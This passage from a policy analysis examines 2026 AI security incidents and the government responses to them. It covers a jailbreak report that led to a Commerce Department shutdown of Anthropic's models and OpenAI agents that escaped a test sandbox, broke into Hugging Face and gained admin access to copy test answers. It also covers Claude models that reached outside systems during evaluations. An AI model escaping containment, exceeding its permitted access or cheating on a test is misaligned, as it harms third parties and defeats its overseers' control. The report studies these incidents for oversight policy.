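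This leniency towards the labs is partly due to how distillation works. A lab can lock away its weights, but it has to send answers to customers to stay in business, and no security standard could make it impossible to train another model on those answers. The copying companies are few, identifiable and mostly beyond the reach of American courts, so sanctions and export controls are the obvious tools. But export law was a poor fit for the model itself. According to Wiley, the Commerce Department had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it, although the government did place export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

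The labs also had good reasons to act without a government mandate. Every successful distillation campaign helps a competitor, and exposing one discredits that competitor. OpenAI did not publicise the breach of its forum, but both it and Anthropic publicised distillation. A reporting duty would therefore probably have given the government less new information about distillation than about the forum breach.

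This explanation works less well for the lack of a duty to verify customers. Banks have to check their customers' identities even though no check stops all money laundering, and the government had already applied the idea to AI hardware. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China on condition that the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The American labs whose models Chinese companies were copying could still decide for themselves whether to make such checks.

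That choice is defensible, because identity checks put off honest customers and resellers with 20,000 accounts would find ways around weak ones. But the Ding case suggests that the government generally prefers to act against whoever takes the technology. Better controls at Google could have prevented much of Ding's copying, so a duty on the company was a reasonable option, yet the government acted only against Ding and the Chinese firms. The response to distillation fits the same preference but is only weak evidence for it, because a government without that preference would also have started with the companies doing the copying.

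## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its most capable models, the Commerce Department barred the company from letting any foreign national use them without a licence. Anthropic switched them off for all customers. About a day before the order, officials had heard of a way to bypass the safeguards on one of the models. This came closer than any earlier episode to a breach triggering a binding government response.

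### A model that finds software flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model can find unknown flaws in code that human experts have studied for decades, and can combine several into a working attack. Under a programme called Glasswing, Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. About 40 more US software companies joined after Anthropic consulted the security agencies.

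The limits on access failed on the first day, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get in. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that its members came from a private online forum. They guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Fortune (2026). When the breach was reported in late April, the group still had access, though it had apparently not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond a contractor's systems.

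This was a real breach of a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release, but no binding measure is known to have followed it that spring. The administration even approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, that Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos.

Trust suffered when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm once the government asked. Other news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public.

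### Two voluntary measures in the first week of June

The President's official policy at the time was to leave the labs free. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a system for testing models before release. The agencies would design a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

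Developers could also decline testing, and nothing in the order's section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that some officials had wanted compulsory testing and that Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the order more than a week earlier. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, helped keep the testing voluntary and pushed for the clause against licensing.

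The order's opening section commits to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of its provisions directs labs to guard their models. The order mentions insider risk once, as something to manage when companies let the government use their unreleased models.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence services that did address the labs' security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff, improve the security of data centres and do research that companies could not do alone.

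In *AI 2027*, the White House supplies much of this to OpenBrain after the theft. The memorandum only offers it, and a lab that declined would face no penalty under that paragraph.

The memorandum also names no breach. Most of it is about getting AI to soldiers and analysts faster, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) presents protection against foreign theft as a second aim. The government was becoming more involved in the labs' security because it wanted to rely on their models, which is some evidence for the weaker claim.

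### From launch to shutdown in four days

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against its use in hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

In the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House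 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also testing Fable. Its researchers found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials that had been planned for another topic. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told him the same day, and added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

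According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The company could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

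The order technically allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick appears to have wanted a complete shutdown. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called him that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

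Officials describe more of a negotiation than Anthropic does. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, they spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw Fable as a threat. Either way, only about a day passed between Jassy's warning and the order.

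### How dangerous the finding was

Sacks publicly made the government's case the next day. According to Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, he said that officials had passed on the warning, that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none had passed the bar set by Mythos. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

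In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global reported. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, which it does not seem to have published.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and showed nothing special about Fable, because the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same,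 including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government could apply here. It could restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something new, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

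The officials' alarm can be explained even if Anthropic's tests correctly showed that this jailbreak exposed only ordinary abilities. Fable and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from accessing exceptional hacking abilities, and officials may have taken a small gap as a warning of larger ones. If so, they were asking for something no lab could deliver. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could get around, and many experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way.

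Anthropic has the stronger case on the finding itself. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but it named the models it tested, and Moussouris, who saw the report, backed the company, while the government has offered only assurances.

### Suspected Chinese access and older quarrels

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the subject in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

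This suspicion comes closest in the episode to the trigger in the scenarios, but it is hard to connect with any known breach. The forum users who reached Mythos Preview in April have no reported link to China, and no official appears to have cited them as a reason for the order. Albergotti's source may have meant the South Korean company, in which case Anthropic had granted the access itself. Foreign access also doesn't explain the order's breadth well. Anthropic already barred users in China, so most of the people the order newly affected were in countries friendly to the United States.

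Another explanation is that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic over an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to sign a Pentagon contract allowing "any lawful purpose" unless the contract ruled out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The court called the record offered to justify these actions "slim". In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

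Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the June order. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, which left Sacks's denial open to doubt. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, and said the Commerce Department could end that speculation by explaining the threat.

Lin ruled that one part of the government had already misused a security power against Anthropic, so the suspicion is reasonable. But relations had been improving since April. Bessent had worked with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles to re-engage Anthropic, according to Axios. Later in June, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Officials made a request of OpenAI but threatened Anthropic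 with prosecution, so the quarrel may have affected how harshly they acted, though it probably does not explain why they cared about models this capable.

### An export licence for using a model

Lutnick issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Export controls normally take the form of published rules that list which goods and technologies need a licence. An is-informed letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. The order applied to people inside the United States under the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country.

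The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce Department regulations allow the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

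Lawyers raised several doubts about stretching these powers to the use of a model:

- The military intelligence provision covers a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the choice odd and noted that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.
- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. President Biden's diffusion rule had covered only weights.
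- Customers used the models remotely, and the order contradicted the department's long-held view, set out in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use is not an export.
- The regulations exempt some widely distributed software, which might have included a model on sale to the public.

The third objection seems the most damaging. The department's contrary opinions were still on its website, and Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Free speech law could also pose a problem, since courts have treated published code as protected speech.

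An early analysis in Lawfare found the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the one behind the supply chain designation. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but the law firm called a licence requirement for every foreigner unprecedented.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evidence and asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires. None of the questions was about how well Anthropic protected its weights.

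Legion LegalTech, a software company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allows. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether the order was lawful, so the department could issue a similar order again.

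Chris McGuire told the newsletter ChinaTalk that it was odd for the administration to introduce its own export controls on models while still declining to enforce Biden's. Biden's controls at least covered the weights, which are what a foreign thief would take, while the new order mainly restricted who could query the model.

### How the restriction ended

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday, June 14, but two days later the talks were at an impasse. They resumed, and on June 26 Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had played a large part in them. He cited "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners were American organisations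 that run or defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after it began.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| July 1 | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

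To reach that outcome, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. As a result of the change, Fable now refuses more harmless programming requests.

A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. But Anthropic wrote that researchers from the same testing body had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true if officials were comparing the safeguards with the danger of the model rather than with other companies' safeguards.

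Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* calls these "security commitments", but they mostly concern testing and misuse. Only the proposed industry standard might eventually cover the protection of model weights, and Anthropic did not say it would.

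These commitments are voluntary, though Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market. They resemble the defence contract terms in *AI 2027*, which OpenBrain could in theory refuse. OpenAI had seen what might follow a refusal, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, without being ordered to.

### A binding order that did not protect the weights

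The June 12 order easily passes the first of the four tests. It placed a lab under a duty backed by criminal penalties, and the lab complied within five hours.

The letter included no reason for the order, but Sacks publicly blamed the jailbreak the next day. Kessler later denied only that a phone call had been the basis. These statements and the timing are good evidence that the jailbreak report prompted the order, though suspicions about China may have contributed.

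On the third test, the NSA was already asking for emergency controls before the jailbreak, if the Post is right. But the President had not agreed to them. Ten days earlier he had signed an order disclaiming compulsory licensing of new models, and the government had let the June 9 release go ahead. Jassy's warning therefore probably determined when the controls came, and perhaps whether they came at all. This causal link is stronger than in any of the earlier cases.

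The order fails the fourth test because it restricted access to the models and set no standard for guarding weights. Read literally, it would have kept foreign employees away from the models, a crude protection against insiders, but the June 26 letter exempted those employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The new classifier does not help against theft either, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without it. Lutnick wrote in the letter that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so officials may have asked about security in private. Neither side has said that officials demanded improvements.

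In the April case, unauthorised users had Mythos Preview for weeks, and the government is not known to have ordered anything. In June, friendly researchers reported a flaw in Fable that had harmed nobody, and the government shut the model down in about a day. The main difference was that Fable was on sale to the public, so officials feared what ordinary customers might do with it. That fear leads naturally to limits on use. The theft of a model would raise a different fear, and the June order does not show that officials would respond to it with security requirements. It does show that they can bind a lab overnight without a new law, and that a declared policy against licensing will not necessarily stop them.

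## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, about two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two days after OpenAI admitted this, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier AI. The sponsors had drafted most of both bills before the public knew about the intrusion, so the timing alone does not show that the breach pushed them to act.

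### Two statements, five days apart

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had found an intruder in part of its production systems earlier that week. An autonomous AI agent had run the entire attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible or which model powered it.

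On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. The company had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to copy the test answers. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services. It said the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public, and that the company had since deactivated and encrypted it.

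OpenAI published a technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the prototype was the main driver of the intrusion, and the agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

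The investigation also showed a drawback of the safeguards that officials had pressed Anthropic to tighten in June. Hugging Face wanted AI to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried commercial frontier models, but they blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from Z.AI, one of the six Chinese companies that US agencies later accused of distillation. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

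### Anthropic checks its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by an outside party and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Anthropic later blamed a misconfigured test environment.

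These failures were very rare in Anthropic's testing, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Those two might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet.

On August 4, the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

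The labs were much more open than OpenAI had been in 2023, when it didn't tell the public or the FBI about the intrusion into its staff forum. OpenAI had less choice this time, because Hugging Face had already published an account and gone to law enforcement. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of a change in attitude, since no outsider seems to have been about to expose the intrusions. Anthropic probably found it easier to admit three small intrusions, though, because OpenAI had admitted a large one nine days earlier.

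### Testing the incident against the state definition

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but all three state laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way, so the analysis would be the same under each.

Three of the laws' four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the attack on Hugging Face did not cause enough to qualify as any of them. The agents' escape was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but under the laws, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and OpenAI did not report that the agents had copied any weights.

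The remaining possibility is that the models deceived their developer. Arnold and Llerena break the provision on deception into three elements, all of which must be present.

| Element | Reason to think it is met | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The models bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may have used every means available without trying to hide it |
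| This happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company | The models were in the middle of a hacking test |
| It shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The models carried out a real cyberattack that no human had asked for | Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

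The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking ability alone doesn't prove much. A regulator could reply that the laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI's models had just carried one out. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous losses, and the theft of test answers is fairly weak evidence of that.

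The deception element depends on facts that were not public in July. OpenAI's August report slightly strengthens the argument for reporting, because the agents had obtained credentials for several internal systems, and using someone else's credentials is a form of impersonation. But getting through a company's defences is not the same as deceiving it, and the laws don't define deception.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the incident was arguably not reportable. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials later took the same view. Older laws on personal data breaches don't fill the gap, because they mostly require notification from the company that held the data, here Hugging Face.

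The definition is also circular in practice. A government wants incident reports partly to find out whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous it is, but the state laws require a report only if the model did deceive its developer and is dangerous. The developer is also the first to judge whether those conditions are met, using evidence that nobody else has.

California would have learned very little from a report anyway, because OpenAI's public statement already contained more than the few details the law requires. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed open questions, including how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how quickly it had detected the attack and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. OpenAI answered the last of these in August, when it voluntarily disclosed that there had been warning signs weeks before. The state had no report on which to base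 its own questions.

Arnold and Llerena want the laws to cover thefts that hurt nobody and failures in models that no customer has used. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, because otherwise the companies that volunteer the most information attract the most scrutiny. Under a wide definition, labs might test their models less rigorously if every alarming result led to an inquiry. To reduce that risk, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report some findings in anonymised and aggregated form.

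### A duty in Europe that later incidents might escape

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the European AI Office, which enforces the act's rules on such models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it apparently had no duty to report its models' attack in California.

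A later incident may not have to be reported if it is not serious enough. The act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, a disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, but it is unclear how bad the results have to be. This uncertainty soon mattered when OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not given it the formal account, including corrective measures, that a report under the act would contain.

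Whether the model has been released could also matter, because the act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model, but the prototype that carried out most of the attack was for internal use only. If such a prototype broke into a company on its own, the developer could argue that the reporting duty did not apply. This gap would be a problem because a lab's most capable models are often unreleased, and the lab may test them with fewer safeguards.

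The EU's voluntary code of practice narrows the first gap for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed it, because it treats cybersecurity breaches as reportable, though only if they are serious. GovAI adds that the European rules do not require an independent investigation after a report.

In October, Euronews described the incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Commission had gained the power to impose fines only on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's statement.

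In Europe, a breach could lead to binding pressure without a new law, a route the scenarios largely leave out. The EU already had a reporting duty and a cybersecurity mandate that it could start to enforce. In December, it was still uncertain whether the EU would use them to make the labs more secure. The Commission told Euractiv that it was assessing the labs' recent security improvements, which is a sign of interest but not an order.

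### Two bills that were older than the breach

Three House bills from the summer of 2026 would have required reports of incidents like this one. The incident can explain little of this legislation, given the bills' dates.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Date on the text | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | June 23 | June 25 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran | July 13 | July 23 |
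| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | July 22, after a discussion draft of June 4 | July 23 |

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the simplest case because Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives three weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure, so the disclosure could not have prompted its introduction. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by his office, he argued that AI systems were becoming more autonomous while the government had no formal way to learn when something went wrong, but he cited no particular breach.

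Under the bill, the Commerce Department would decide which models are risky enough to cover, and their developers would have seven days to report events including a model gaining unauthorised access to systems, the theft of weights, and attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success. Near misses would also count if only luck prevented serious harm. Penalties could reach $2 million per day of violation. A lab would have to report a stolen model even if nobody was hurt, but the bill would not require it to improve the model's security.

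The bill would also bar any government from using the information in a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies could still use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, which might or might not include ordering a lab to tighten its security after a theft. The restriction gives companies a reason to be candid. It could also make a breach less likely to lead to a mandate, because a lab that had reported a theft could argue that the government may not use its report as grounds for new security requirements.

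Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connected the presentation of the AI Kill Switch Act with the incident, and the timing partly supports this. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly and eight days before OpenAI did. The incident therefore can't have given the sponsors the idea for the bill, though it may have helped them win attention or choose the day to present it.

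Covered developers would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, in proportion to the severity of the incident. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. These powers would be useful against a rogue agent that still runs on its developer's computers, but would do little about stolen weights, because a thief's copy runs on machines that the developer can't switch off.

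### The FRONTIER Act and the security of weights

The FRONTIER Act is the most ambitious of the three, and its origins are harder to determine. Obernolte and Trahan had published a much longer discussion draft on June 4 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Seven weeks later, they introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier models as a separate bill with four other sponsors, two from each party.

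One sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, cited the breach in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). She noted that an advanced system had just escaped its developer's testing environment and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The other five sponsors cited the pace of AI progress, the danger of catastrophic harm or the need for a single national standard.

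Any influence the incident had on the bill would most likely appear in the changes from the draft. The bill shortens the deadline for developers to report an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, but New York and Illinois had already chosen 72 hours. The bill also adds a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary already describes this power, and its file name is dated July 21, the day OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's disclosure five days earlier could have had some effect, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known then that a frontier lab was responsible.

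The government's June order on Anthropic's models more likely inspired the emergency power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify its action. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on these grounds. The June letter to Anthropic had given no reasons, so the bill would both create an emergency power and limit one the administration had already claimed.

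The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has much stronger reporting provisions than the state laws. It treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under the act, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the July attack, and a lab that discovered a foreign theft of its weights would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

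The bill also comes close to a security mandate. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the security of unpublished model weights. The clause is nearly identical to one in California's SB 53, so an incident involving a rogue agent did not inspire it.

The bill goes further than California's law by giving a new Commerce Department official 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks. These must address every required subject, including the protection of weights. The official could read this narrowly and specify only what a framework has to describe, or read it broadly and set a minimum level of protection that companies would have to meet under federal law. On the broader reading, the bill would do what the scenarios expect of a shocked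 government, through a borrowed clause and a rulemaking process that could take several months.

The bill would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and its sponsors name California's, New York's and Illinois's acts as targets. If the Commerce Department wrote weak requirements, states could not impose stronger ones.

None of the three bills appears to have become law by December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In mid-September, two months after the attack, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation. The White House responded separately in the autumn.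 Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on November 30 that companies still decided how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

### When the lab is the source of the harm

In *AI 2027*, the government responds by protecting the lab, because the lab is the victim and its model is a national asset. In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's models caused the harm and Hugging Face was the victim. No foreign power is known to have gained anything, and the United States did not lose an advantage that better security for model weights would have preserved.

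Lawmakers therefore wanted developers to tell the government when a model escapes and to be able to stop it. A reporting duty is a sensible answer because a company whose test has damaged someone else may prefer to keep quiet, whereas a company that has been robbed usually has some interest in improving its own security. Congress had not passed even that duty by December, which is some evidence of how slowly it reacts to alarming AI incidents but little evidence of what it would do after a foreign theft.

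But the two problems overlap more than the bills suggest. An agent with administrator-level access to part of a lab's cloud is in a similar position to a disgruntled employee, one of the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. Strict limits on who can reach the weights and on what can leave the network would help against both. The incident therefore also raised doubts about how well OpenAI could protect its models from theft, and lawmakers could have used it to argue for a security standard. Houchin, the sponsor who cited it, argued instead for transparency and accountability.

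OpenAI voluntarily introduced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". William Saunders, a former employee, had told the Senate in 2024 that the company was reluctant to make this trade-off. OpenAI said the controls would stay in place while it repaired the vulnerabilities, and no American law required it to keep a minimum level of control afterwards.

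## The October 2026 demand that labs report incidents

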